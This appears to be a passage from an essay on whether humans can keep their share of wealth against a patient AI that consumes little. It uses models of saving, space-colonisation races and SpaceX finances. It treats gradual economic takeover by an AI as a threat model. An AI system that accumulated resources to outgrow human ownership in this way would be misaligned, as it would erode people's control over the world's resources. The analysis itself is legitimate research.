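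A restaurant bill also passes money from one person to another, but a dinner isn't purely a transfer, because the restaurant uses up resources to make it. If the bill is $100 and the food, fuel and work were worth $100, the diner loses $100 and the restaurant gains nothing, so $100 of resources is gone. If the dinner took only $60 of resources to make, the other $40 is profit, which is a transfer. When a person owns the restaurant, that $40 stays with humans, who lose only $60 in total. When an AI owns it, humans lose the whole $100 and the AI gains $40. Human wealth therefore depends on who sells to humans as well as how much they consume, at least where sellers can charge more than their costs.

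### A budget of 4% a year

Suppose humans spend 4% of their wealth each year as follows. The amounts and retained fractions are hypothetical, and evidence for particular cases comes later.

| Outlay | Spent, % of wealth | Retained fraction | Used up, % of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Space | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Giving | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Schooling and trusts for heirs | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
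| Total | 4.0 | | 1.9 |

The effective consumption rate is 1.9%, less than half of what humans spend. If they start with 99 parts of wealth to the AI's one, and the AI uses up nothing, parity comes after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.019} \approx 242 \text{ years}$$

Counting all 4% as consumption would put parity only 115 years away. Giving uses up the most wealth in this budget. Spending on space uses up more than ordinary household consumption does, even though three fifths of the space spending remains as usable wealth.

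Suppose accountants book everything spent on space and heirs as investment. They would then record consumption of 1.5%, which implies parity after 306 years. This overstates how safe humans are, while counting all spending as consumption understates it. Some human goals do require growth, but that doesn't justify treating everything people spend on them as saving.

Real national accounts would contain both kinds of error. Under the American rules set out in a companion chapter by BEA (2019), a settlement built by a company would count wholly as investment, as would the research behind it. School fees and the running costs of charities would count as consumption. Suppose that half of the money for heirs goes on fees and half into trusts, and that charities spend everything they receive on running costs. The accounts would then show consumption of 0.5% by households, 1% through charities and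 0.5% on schooling, for a total of 2%, with parity after 230 years. This is close to 242 years by coincidence, because the accounts overstate what humans use up on schooling and giving by roughly as much as they understate it for space. These errors would no longer roughly cancel in a society that spent more on rockets and less on schools.

The forecast is most sensitive to the retained fraction for space because space takes the most money. Parity would come after 164 years if the settlement retained nothing (an effective rate of 2.8%) and after 353 years if it retained everything (1.3%). Doubling the market return to 20% would cut the settlement's retained fraction to 0.3 and bring parity forward to about 196 years, even if the other fractions stayed the same.

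All of these figures assume that humans give nothing to the AI. Christiano worried more about such gifts than about people who merely drop out of the competition, and the share formula supports his view. If humans destroyed one of their 99 units on the first day, parity would come about six months sooner. If they gave that unit to the AI, the starting ratio would fall from 99:1 to 98:2, and parity would come 37 years sooner. The retained fraction is zero in both cases because it measures only what humans lose, so a gift to an AI needs a separate entry for what the AI gains.

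### Risk, assets that are hard to sell, and whose values count

The retained fraction uses market values, which can mislead when a group stakes much of its wealth on one project. A venture that is equally likely to return 2.2 times the stake or nothing returns 1.1 times its cost on average, so it seems to retain more than 100% of the wealth spent on it. But a group that staked all its wealth on ten such ventures in a row would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left.

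Trammell and Patel discuss the Kelly rule, a formula for investing to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For this venture, the stake under this rule is one twelfth of one's wealth. They explain that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. An AI that cared only about its long-run share could follow it without regret. People who long for a city on Mars might stake much more, and the project's average return would not show the danger. A small investor with many other holdings can ignore this danger, but humanity can't if Mars is its largest holding.

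Assets that are hard to sell have more than one plausible value. Kermani and Ma found that even for the typical bankrupt company, the going-concern value was twice what the assets would fetch if sold separately. The going-concern value is right for a settlement if its owners can sell it whole, or keep it running and spend its income elsewhere, but the break-up value is right if they might have to abandon it. The two values could easily give retained fractions of 0.6 and 0.3 for the same settlement, and choosing between them requires guessing which situation the owners will face.

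Break-up values also tend to fall when many owners want to sell. Kermani and Ma estimate that when an industry's sales growth is 10 percentage points lower, its assets recover about 1.5 points less. This effect is reassuringly small, but it was measured in ordinary downturns and is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone gave up on a planet at once. They also found that uncertainty reduces investment more when equipment is hard to resell, and that the estimated effect disappears if equipment keeps its full value in a sale. Businesses behave as if they value being able to change their minds, and that ability should be worth even more to a species that has not yet decided what it wants.

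Prices can also be too low. Trammell and Patel point out that outsiders struggle to value private companies whose value comes from secret technology, so small investors offer less for them than large, well-informed investors do. A settlement company with many untested inventions might look like a poor investment to most buyers but be an excellent one.

How much usable wealth remains depends on whose values count, which can't be determined from market prices. A fortune that passes to heirs is still wealth for humans as a group, but it may no longer serve the founder's values. If a trust retains 0.9 of her fortune and heirs who share her aims control only half of that, 0.45 of the fortune still serves those aims. Gifts between people cancel out for humans as a group, but not for the founder, because money she gives to her opponents is lost to her cause.

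Even one person's values can be ambiguous. Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean what a person would want after an ideal process of reflection. He admits that this might fail, for example if reflection made him selfish and opposed to what he values now. A religious community that endows a monastery may count the endowment as fully retained as long as its successors keep the faith. If reflection would lead the community to abandon the faith, the endowment is retained only if they could then use it for something else, which the founders may have taken great care to prevent.

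## Wanting wealth for its own sake

The simplest expansive end is wealth itself. When someone buys shares for the pleasure of owning them, the whole outlay remains usable wealth, so it adds nothing to their effective consumption rate. The sociologist Max Weber called the pursuit of wealth as an end the spirit of capitalism, and economists who model this taste often borrow his phrase. The taste is a good limiting case because if even people who love wealth for itself lose ground to a patient AI, people who want wealth for rockets or universities will probably struggle too.

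### A second reward for saving

In the standard model of saving, a household gets utility $u(c)$ from each year's consumption $c$. It multiplies next year's utility by a factor $\beta$, which is slightly below 1, and lower for impatient households. Models with a love of wealth add a second term, so that each year is worth

$$u(c) + v(w)$$

where $w$ is the household's wealth at the start of the year.

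Suppose the household is deciding whether to consume one more dollar now or keep it for a year. Consuming it adds $u'(c)$, the marginal utility of consumption. If the household keeps the dollar, it starts next year a dollar richer, which adds $v'(w')$, and it can then consume the dollar plus the return, which adds $(1+r)u'(c')$. (A prime on $c$ or $w$ marks next year, while a prime on $u$ or $v$ marks the gain from one more dollar.) Both gains arrive next year, so the household discounts them by $\beta$. If its plan is already the best available, consuming the dollar and keeping it must be equally good:

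$$u'(c) = \beta\big[(1+r)\,u'(c') + v'(w')\big]$$

This is the saving condition in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* (Suen, 2012). Without the last term, it is the textbook condition.

To see what the last term does, write $1/\beta$ as $1+\rho$, where $\rho$ is the household's discount rate, and suppose that consumption stays the same from year to year. The condition becomes

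$$\frac{v'(w)}{u'(c)} = \rho - r$$

The left side is what owning a dollar for a year is worth to the household, measured in dollars of consumption. Take a household with a discount rate of 8% in a market that pays 5%. If it cared only about consumption, it would run its savings down, because a 5% return is too little to make it willing to wait. But if it values owning an extra dollar for a year as much as consuming three cents, the return and the value of ownership add up to 8%, and it keeps its wealth. It is as impatient to consume as before, but it saves like a household with a discount rate of 5%.

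### How the richest people save

The economist Christopher Carroll thought that the saving of the richest American households could not be explained without something like $v(w)$. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), he first tried the usual explanation, that people save for their own later consumption and as a cushion against bad luck. His simulated rich households held far less wealth, relative to their incomes, than the richest 1% in American surveys, even when he cut their discount rate from 3% a year to zero.

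The real households didn't seem to plan to spend the money either. An annuity pays an income until its owner dies, so it suits anyone who wants to spend all their wealth before death. Households over 65 held on average about 55% of their wealth in annuities and similar forms, counting Social Security and their homes. The richest 1% of households held 10% of theirs this way. Carroll acknowledges that annuity markets work badly and that rich people may keep cash for medical disasters, but their wealth showed no noticeable decline in old age.

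The richest households don't seem to have been saving mainly for their heirs. Only 2% named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. If heirs were the main reason, rich old people without children should have been spending freely, but essentially none of them said they spent more than their income, although the sample was small.

Carroll concluded that the rich either want wealth as an end or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or social status, that makes them behave as if they did. In his simplest model, a person divides lifetime wealth $w$ between consumption and what is left at the end. With $u(c) = -1/c$ and $v = \ln(1 + w - c)$, the best choice for anyone with at least one unit of wealth is

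$$c = \frac{-1+\sqrt{5+4w}}{2}$$

Someone with one unit of wealth consumes all of it, while someone with 10 units keeps 71% and someone with 10,000 keeps 99%. This doesn't require exceptional greed, only that the pleasure of owning more fades more slowly than the pleasure of consuming more. Carroll points out that people run out of ideas for what to consume quite early. When he wrote, Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion, and at a 10% return he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last just to stop getting richer. Most things people think of as luxuries, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets.

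Economists can explain any behaviour by assuming that people enjoy it, a complaint Carroll quotes from Joan Robinson. He defends the assumption that people enjoy wealth for its own sake by pointing to how rich people describe themselves. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money a way of keeping score. Others spoke of power, and some spoke of the good they meant to do. Carroll is suspicious of this last motive, though he notes that many universities owe their endowments to such people. This testimony is weak evidence, since people who have made a great deal of money are not neutral witnesses to why they wanted it. I would put more weight on the behaviour of the old people who didn't spend.

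A love of wealth also affects when people give money away. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, models a person who values consumption, gifts made while alive, wealth still in hand and, at death, the bequest. When he raises the weight on wealth in hand, consumption and lifetime gifts both fall in every year. Other people receive more money in the end, but later, through wills. This could explain why rich Americans make so few gifts while alive, even though giving earlier would often save estate tax. It could also explain why they leave money to charity at death, even though they lose the income-tax deduction by waiting. Kaplow suggests that trusts and private foundations appeal to such donors partly because the donors can still feel that the money is theirs.

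Delaying a gift helps the human share of wealth for as long as the delay lasts, because nobody can consume a gift before the donor makes it. Kaplow also points out that people who love wealth end up holding more of it than others, so they can matter a great deal to total saving even if they are rare.

### The household that ends up with everything

The result that threatens impatient humans comes from models without $v$. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep raising their consumption, and those whose rate is above it keep cutting theirs. Society therefore splits into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the greatest conceivable utility, which he assumed a finite income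 could buy. Thrifty families stop saving when they reach bliss, so several can share the capital even if some are more patient than others.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model*, proved a harsher version, in which nobody reaches bliss. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it equals the lowest discount rate in the population. The most patient household then keeps its wealth constant. Every other household finds the return too low to justify waiting, so it spends all its wealth and lives on wages.

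Suen shows that a love of wealth can prevent this. Suppose that the return is 4%, that $u$ is the logarithm of consumption, and that $v$ is 0.1 times the logarithm of wealth. Two households each earn 16 a year in wages, one with a discount rate of 5% and the other with 6%. In Becker's model, both would end up with nothing at that return. When $v$ is included, the first holds wealth of about 267 and the second holds 100. The less patient household is poorer, but it keeps some wealth because owning each dollar matters more to it as its wealth shrinks.

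This exception depends on wages, which full automation would remove. If both households live entirely on their 4% return, each consumes 4% of its wealth a year. Owning a dollar for a year is then worth 0.4 cents of consumption to each of them, however rich or poor they are. The first household needs 1 cent to keep its wealth steady, and the second needs 2 cents. A different return could keep one household's wealth steady, but not both, and in the long run the more patient household ends up owning everything, as in Becker's model.

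Suen lists other exceptions, including progressive taxes and owners large enough to influence the return on capital. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) combines such owners with discount rates that depend on consumption, and in its model every owner keeps some capital. An AI that owned much of the world's capital would also influence the return on it, so to avoid lowering its own returns it might save less than its patience alone would lead it to.

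### Does the love of wealth wear off?

Suppose there are no wages and the return stays constant, as it might under full automation. A human who loves wealth competes with an AI that consumes nothing. Whether the human can hold his share depends on how quickly the pleasure of owning more declines as he gets richer.

With logarithmic $u$, the saving condition makes his consumption grow at about $r - \rho + c\,v'(w)$ a year, while his wealth grows at $r - c/w$. If he consumes a steady fraction of his wealth, the two rates are equal, which gives

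$$\frac{c}{w} = \frac{\rho}{1 + w\,v'(w)}$$

The outcome depends on $w\,v'(w)$, which measures how much he would enjoy a given percentage increase in his wealth. The table uses a 5% return and a 4% discount rate.

| Pleasure from owning wealth, $v(w)$ | Fraction consumed each year as he gets richer | Against an AI that consumes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at a ceiling | Rises back towards 4% | His share goes to zero, eventually as fast as if he didn't love wealth |
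| $3 \ln w$ | Stays at 1% | His share goes to zero, but more slowly |
| Grows with the square root of $w$ | Falls towards zero | His share falls for a while and then levels off |

In the middle row, loving wealth has exactly the same effect as a lower discount rate. If these humans start with 99 times the AI's wealth, the AI takes 460 years to catch up instead of 115. They would also outgrow any rival that consumed more than 1% of its wealth a year. But a taste for wealth of this strength can't stop a rival that consumes less from eventually overtaking them, even if the taste never fades.

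In the bottom row, the wealth-lover's consumption eventually grows half as fast as his wealth, so the fraction he consumes shrinks fast enough to limit the total loss. Strictly, $v$ only has to flatten more slowly than $u$, which is what economists mean when they call wealth a luxury good. Carroll's example meets this condition even though its $v$ is logarithmic, because its $u$ flattens faster.

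The two readings that Carroll found almost impossible to separate in household data can belong in different rows. If people want wealth because it ranks them above their neighbours, then $v$ depends on their wealth relative to the average. When everyone gets richer together, neither this ratio nor $w\,v'(w)$ changes, which puts status-seekers in the middle row. People who enjoy the sheer size of a fortune could be in the bottom row.

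Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gives the capitalists in his model of AI investment a taste that never wears off at all. Their utility each year is $\log c + \theta W$, so the billionth dollar is as nice to own as the first. In a steady state, the return at which they are willing to hold wealth $W$ is

$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

Capitalists who love wealth and have a discount rate of 6% require a return of 3% when $\theta W$ is 1 and 2% when it is 2. As AI takes over workers' tasks, income shifts to these capitalists, who save more and accept a lower return, so a larger stock of capital becomes worth holding. The economy can then settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. Moving from the first to the second takes a period of excessive optimism, in which the capitalists consume less to pay for the investment and are later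 exposed to the fall in prices. The capital remains if they have built enough before prices fall. Without the love of wealth ($\theta = 0$), the high-capital state generally doesn't exist.

All of Caballero's capitalists are alike, so he doesn't test them against a more patient owner. But his utility function implies that if the return is constant and below their discount rate, a rich enough capitalist consumes a fixed sum, $(\rho - r)/\theta$, every year for ever and reinvests the rest. If humans with 99 units do this and the sum is 1 unit, their consumption has a present value of 20 units at a 5% return. The AI's share then rises from 1% to 1.25% and stops. Humans with less than 20 units couldn't afford this plan, and their wealth would fall to zero.

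*The Preference for Wealth and Inequality* (Michau, Ono and Schlegl, 2023) finds a similar threshold in a fuller model where wealth is a luxury good. Whenever the interest rate exceeds the economy's growth rate, households above some level of wealth get richer without limit and those below it fall back. The paper compares this with differences in patience, which also produce extreme inequality but work the same way at every level of wealth. Because the threshold applies to each household separately, humans could own 99% of everything between them and still mostly be too poor individually for the desire for wealth to keep them accumulating it. An AI system that manages one large fortune doesn't have this problem.

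On the other hand, a few people who love wealth for its own sake could be enough to keep most wealth in human hands. If people who consumed almost nothing initially owned a tenth of human wealth, or 9.9 units, the AI's share would approach only about 9%, even if everyone else's share went to zero. That small group would then own nearly all human wealth, which is not what most people want when they hope that humans keep their share.

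The weak point is how long the taste for wealth lasts. In their simulations, Michau and his co-authors assume that a fifth of households have it and that a dynasty keeps it for three generations on average, after which the heirs gradually spend the savings. They chose this assumption to be realistic rather than measuring it, but it seems generous if anything. Three generations is less than a century, and an AI with stable aims would never have an heir who preferred to spend the savings.

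### The miser objection

Even if some humans love wealth enough, for long enough, to keep pace with the AI, their wealth achieves nothing if nobody ever uses it, because wealth is useful for what people can do with it. Humans who kept 99% of the world's resources by never using them would gain little from them.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, show how a reasonable person could end up hoarding wealth. If she doesn't mind when she consumes, and whatever she saves keeps growing, she does better by waiting this year, and next year she does better by waiting again. She therefore lives in poverty despite having an enormous fortune. John Maynard Keynes mocked the same habit in the rich of his day, who said they were saving for old age or their children. In a passage that Michau and colleagues quote, he wrote that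 "the virtue of the cake was that it was never to be consumed". Caballero's capitalists would have the same problem if the return rose above their discount rate. They would have no best plan, because postponing consumption would improve any plan that included it.

One reply is that unspent wealth still benefits its owner. The wealthy people Carroll describes valued the control it gave them, and Kaplow mentions peace of mind. Owners can use a fortune to deter a hostile bidder or gain access to a minister without spending it. This control matters for humans facing a powerful AI, since whoever controls the data centres can decide what runs on them. Status is a much worse reason for humans as a group to save, because they can't all gain status relative to one another.

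Keynes himself offered another reply, which was that the great accumulations of capital before the First World War had benefited mankind and that a more equal society would never have built them. Other people consume part of what a miser's wealth produces, provided that he owns factories rather than buried gold. Michau and his co-authors find that extreme wealth inequality can coexist with high wages and high consumption for ordinary households. But those households benefit mainly through their wages, so under full automation they would need cheap goods, redistributive taxes or gifts instead.

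The objection also wrongly assumes that keeping a share of wealth means giving up consumption. Suppose that humans with 99 units consume 1 unit in the first year and let consumption grow at 2.5% a year, half the 5% return. After two centuries they consume nearly 150 times as much as at the start. The present value of all their consumption, forever, is 40 units, so the AI's share levels off at 1/60, or about 1.7%. Humans do have to start modestly and let consumption grow more slowly than wealth.

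That leaves the true miser, who wants the wealth itself and would refuse even this. By his own standards, he has what he wants. A critic can say that he has mistaken a means for an end and would realize this if he thought it through. If the critic is right, the mistake is easier to undo than most, because shares are about as flexible as wealth gets, and he or his heirs can still find a use for them. But that will be too late for anyone who needed the money and died while he was keeping it.

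## Settling space

Unlike the miser, someone who wants other worlds settled has a use for wealth. Settlement takes rockets, factories and energy, and each new settlement can produce more of all three, so expanding and accumulating wealth can be almost the same activity. People have also worked out in some detail how settlers could grow first and enjoy the results later.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

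In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin colonising an empty universe from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. Shulman thought the two would claim almost equal shares, even though the Locusts would never stop to enjoy anything. He also thought an even split without waste could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe.

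His reason was that the Eudaimonians don't need to make anybody happy on the way. Both sides send out self-replicating probes, machines that land at a star, build copies of themselves from local materials, and launch the copies towards other stars. During the expansion, the Eudaimonians' probes do the same things as the Locusts' probes. They switch to creating welfare after reaching the most distant galaxies they can.

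The only extra cost is carrying the instruction to switch. A probe of this kind needs an AI, star charts and a large store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this. Data storage would itself be a small part of a probe that also carries fuel, engines and manufacturing equipment, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion:

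$$10^{10}\ \text{light-years} \times 10^{-12} = 0.01\ \text{light-years}$$

While the Locusts cover ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. At close to the speed of light, they arrive about four days late. Supernovae or the uneven spacing of stars would cause much longer delays. Shulman's figures are guesses, but even a penalty a million times larger would put the Eudaimonians only 10,000 light-years behind, a fraction of the width of the Milky Way.

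The probes don't need to carry a description of a happy life. Shulman suggested instructing them to obey later orders, sent out behind the frontier. The Eudaimonians could then claim a galaxy before deciding what to do with it, which would keep the resources flexible in Christiano's sense.

### Why the race must end

The expansion of the universe limits how much a tiny speed penalty could harm the Eudaimonians, because it puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a limit of about 15 billion light-years, even for a probe travelling at the speed of light. Suppose the two sides start ten light-years apart and the Eudaimonians are slower by one part in a trillion. The Locusts would have to travel ten trillion light-years, about 650 times that limit, to gain a lead of ten light-years. If the race went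 on for ever, they could much later surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything beyond.

The formula for shares of wealth assumes that growth can continue forever, so even a tiny gap in consumption eventually reduces the bigger spender's share to almost nothing. In a finite universe, growth must end, and a small enough gap would have little effect on the shares before then.

The Eudaimonians' goals must also stay the same until the switch, which could be billions of years away. Animals pick up mutations in every generation, but computers can correct copying errors by comparing spare copies of their data. Shulman expected serious mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer in probes than in living things. But error correction wouldn't stop an intelligent probe from deliberately revising its goals.

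The settlements must also be defensible. A commenter on the post pointed out that otherwise the Eudaimonians may have to spend all their resources on attack and defence just to survive. Sandberg assumes that settlements are safe because their owners can threaten to destroy everything before an invader gets it. That threat deters only invaders who want the resources, and Locusts who just wanted their rivals gone might welcome the destruction.

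A reply in the comments suggested that Eudaimonians who couldn't hold a star system for long could at least use it up quickly. Sandberg thinks such haste might be very wasteful. By his figures, most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future, and using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of $10^{30}$.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier described a much bleaker race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever reaches it first. He also assumed that colonists want different things and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to take over the frontier.

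Suppose a colony at the frontier can launch $N$ probes, of which one in $A$ survives the journey. If $N/A$ is greater than one, the colony's descendants multiply. Some of them could then give up a little of this growth for speed, by leaving sooner or flying further, and pull ahead of everyone else. They would become the new frontier, and others could do the same to them. The frontier settles at the highest speed colonists can sustain, where

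$$\frac{N}{A} = 1$$

When colonists give up nearly all their growth in exchange for speed, only one of the probes launched from each star survives, on average, to found another colony.

Durable probes are extremely valuable in this race. If one ordinary probe in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger raises the survival rate to one in a million, because the new chance of survival is the square root of the old one. A million of the tougher probes would therefore yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

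Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind the frontier but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up rather than settle down to enjoy what is left. They also have infinite patience for any investment whose returns keep pace with the frontier. So competition could produce something like the patient AI in the argument about wealth, even if nobody set out to build one.

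In the first comment under the post, Hanson accepted much of Shulman's answer. He agreed that people who control a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources. But he said they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use each star for their own purposes only when it is too far behind the frontier to help. He added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. This is a good reply, but a human still has to write the program and then not change it.

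The Eudaimonians would also burn some resources for speed early in the race, when going a little faster can win many new colonies. They would stop as the reachable universe fills up and extra speed wins fewer colonies, while the Locusts would go on dismantling solar systems for a tiny chance of catching up with the frontier.

Sandberg doubts that the race would consume much in any case. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so selection acts on them over many generations, whereas Sandberg's probes make long jumps between galaxies. Sandberg calculates that even the fastest practical expansion would use a very small fraction of the resources within reach. He makes an exception for rivals who have already reached the highest possible speed and keep launching more probes to improve their odds of winning. Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate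 during a crucial era.

Sandberg's analysis also implies that a share of wealth need not turn into the same share of space, which raises the stakes for humans competing with an AI. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer group can send the same probes to the same destinations a little faster and claim everything. Humans would then win the universe if they launched while they were richer, but get nothing if they launched after the AI had caught up. The outcome is less extreme if secrecy gives the weaker side a chance, or if dust and radiation limit both sides to the same top speed.

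### What Bezos and Musk want their money for

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has called his space company, Blue Origin, his "most important work", according to the NZ Herald. In a 2018 interview, he said the only way he could see to use such a large fortune was "by converting my Amazon winnings into space travel". Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos says he liquidates a whopping $1 billion of Amazon stock* reported that he was selling about $1 billion of shares a year for this, out of a fortune of $127 billion. He wanted to avoid what he called a "civilisation of stasis", and SmartCompany quotes him as saying that the solar system could easily support a trillion people.

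A billion dollars was about 0.8% of his wealth. Even if the money had left Blue Origin with nothing of value, spending at that rate would have taken about 88 years to halve his wealth relative to that of an AI that consumed nothing. But his remark is weak evidence that a love of space makes people save, because he had already made the fortune and was looking for something expensive enough to spend it on.

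Elon Musk told a space conference in Mexico in 2016 that his only reason for accumulating personal assets was to contribute as much as he could to making life multiplanetary. Someone whose goal requires growth would say this, but the claim also flatters him, so his company's contracts and accounts are better evidence of his motive.

In January 2026, the board of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, granted him a billion restricted shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in June, sets out the terms. The shares vest in 15 portions as the company's market value passes milestones from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but none vest until SpaceX has also established a permanent human colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Musk can vote all the shares in the meantime.

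The award could make a colony profitable for Musk even if other shareholders lost a great deal of money on it. Apart from restricted shares and options, he and his trusts own about 4.8 billion shares, or 36% of the company. At a market value of $7.5 trillion, the award's billion shares would be worth about $574 billion, if the total number of shares stayed the same. He would gain overall as long as the colony reduced the company's value by less than about $1.6 trillion, or $1.6 million for each inhabitant. The award would only move wealth from other shareholders to Musk, but any real loss on the colony would reduce total human wealth.

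### Satellites, rockets and a city on Mars

SpaceX has so far invested mostly in things that an ordinary investor might buy. In *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, Sriram (2026) reports that AI took $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion the company invested in the third quarter of 2026. Its AI revenue came mostly from renting computing capacity to other companies. If Musk is accumulating resources for Mars, he is currently doing so largely by building data centres.

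Starlink, its satellite internet service, also makes money. The connectivity business, which is mainly Starlink, earned an operating profit of $2.37 billion that quarter, according to Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). For 2025, Tunguz, an investor who analysed the filing, gives an operating profit of $4.4 billion and capital spending of $4.2 billion.

These figures allow a rough estimate of Starlink's retained fraction. SpaceX expects its satellites to last three to five years, so the equipment now in use might have cost five years of capital spending at the 2025 rate, or $21 billion. If the 2025 profit continued forever, it would be worth $44 billion at a market return of 10%. The retained fraction would then be about 2.1, so spending on satellites would have left humans richer than investing the same money in the market. Even at a 20% return, the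 fraction would be about 1. The estimate ignores taxes and past research spending, and new satellites may earn less than old ones. Sriram reports that average monthly revenue per subscriber has fallen from $99 in 2023 to $69, as Starlink expands into cheaper markets.

The rocket business is harder to judge because it includes the development of Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket. The space segment lost $657 million in 2025, according to New Space Economy (2026). jmaietta's summary of the filing puts that year's research and development on Starship at about $3 billion, so without it the segment would have made a profit of roughly $2.3 billion. But the accounts don't cleanly separate launches from satellites. Only 10 of the company's 38 launches in the second quarter of 2026 were for outside customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

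The segment's capital spending of $3.8 billion and the research on Starship together come to an outlay of $6.8 billion for 2025. To retain its full value at a 10% return, this outlay must eventually add $680 million a year to profits. That seems possible, since Starship flew its first mission for revenue in the third quarter of 2026, carrying 26 Starlink satellites of a new and much more capable type. A more cautious assumption of $510 million a year gives a retained fraction of 0.75.

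SpaceX doesn't report a budget for a Mars city, so any estimate of its retained fraction depends on invented figures. Suppose that $40 of every $100 goes on ships, factories and launch sites on Earth, which retain 0.75 of their cost because they can also launch satellites. The other $60 goes on freight and on buildings on Mars. If the city produces only enough to pay for its own air, heat and repairs, that $60 leaves no usable wealth, and the retained fraction for the whole project is 0.3. (Martians would be human, so anything else they produced would count as human wealth even if none of it reached Earth.)

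The city might do worse than that. Suppose that for every $100 of construction, keeping people there costs $5 a year more than keeping the same people on Earth. At a 10% return, paying this forever has a present cost of $50, which lowers the retained fraction to −0.2. A negative fraction means the builders would have spent their money and also taken on a debt. An investor can shut down a factory that loses money, but nobody could decently stop sending supplies to a million people.

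| Outlay | Main assumption | Retained fraction at a 10% return | At a 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 2025 profit continues on $21 billion of equipment | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Rockets, including Starship | 2025 outlay adds $510 million a year to profits | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Mars city that covers its own upkeep | 40% of the cost goes on equipment useful on Earth | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Mars city that needs support | As above, plus 5% of the construction cost a year | −0.2 | −0.1 |

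These differences are large enough to change the forecast for humans as a group. If all the space money in the earlier hypothetical budget were spent on a Mars city that needed support, parity with the AI would come after about 148 years instead of 242.

The spending that retains the most value has the least to do with Mars. People who want a city there can save like ordinary investors while they prepare, then use up much of their savings when they build it.

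### Why people cost more than probes

A probe that uses its own engine to slow down at its destination must carry fuel for braking. For a perfect engine, Sandberg gives the minimum mass of the probe as

$$m = m_{\text{payload}}\; e^{\tanh^{-1}(v/c)}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $c$ is the speed of light. At 87% of the speed of light, the probe must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload, and with realistic engines it must weigh far more. Because the mass grows in proportion to the payload, and the energy needed to launch it grows in proportion to the mass, heavy payloads are very expensive. Sandberg mentions proposals for payloads of 500 tons and of 30 grams. Sending the heavier one takes about 17 million times as much energy.

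Even 500 tons is not much for carrying living people. The International Space Station, which has slightly less mass, usually houses about seven astronauts and needs regular supplies. Travellers need air, food, water and shielding for the whole journey and somewhere to live when they arrive, whereas a probe can switch itself off on the way and build what it needs from local materials.

Probes can also fail in large numbers without anyone dying. Hanson's frontier depends on launching huge numbers of them and losing nearly all, and Sandberg thinks competition might lead groups to launch missions that will probably fail. No decent government would send passengers on those terms. SpaceX says over 99% of its Falcon missions have succeeded, which is excellent for satellites. But if ships with a 1% failure rate carried a million people to Mars, 100 at a time, about 100 ships would fail. If nobody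 on them survived, about 10,000 people would die.

Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid most of these costs because they don't insist on going themselves. They want happy people to live around distant stars, and machines can travel there and then prepare for those people. This strategy doesn't work for someone who wants to stand on Mars, or for a nation that wants its own living citizens to make the journey.

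### Going soon or going eventually

Suppose a Mars city costs $100 billion and its price never changes. At a 10% annual return, someone content to build it in thirty years needs to set aside only about $5.7 billion now, while someone who wants it immediately has to pay the full $100 billion. Building it now therefore uses more than $94 billion that could have stayed invested.

Waiting can even get travellers to distant places sooner. If a faster ship will be ready after a delay $d$, it arrives at a destination at distance $L$ before the slower ship does whenever

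$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, and one travelling twice as fast takes 500. The faster ship arrives first even if it leaves 499 years later.

A group can also lose its lead by hurrying. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources spends them on reaching a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. A weaker rival would take 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby space and gathers resources there. To arrive first, it must gather for at least seven years but no more than forty. Sandberg calls the richer group's plan a major strategic mistake, because the group could have claimed the nearby resources first.

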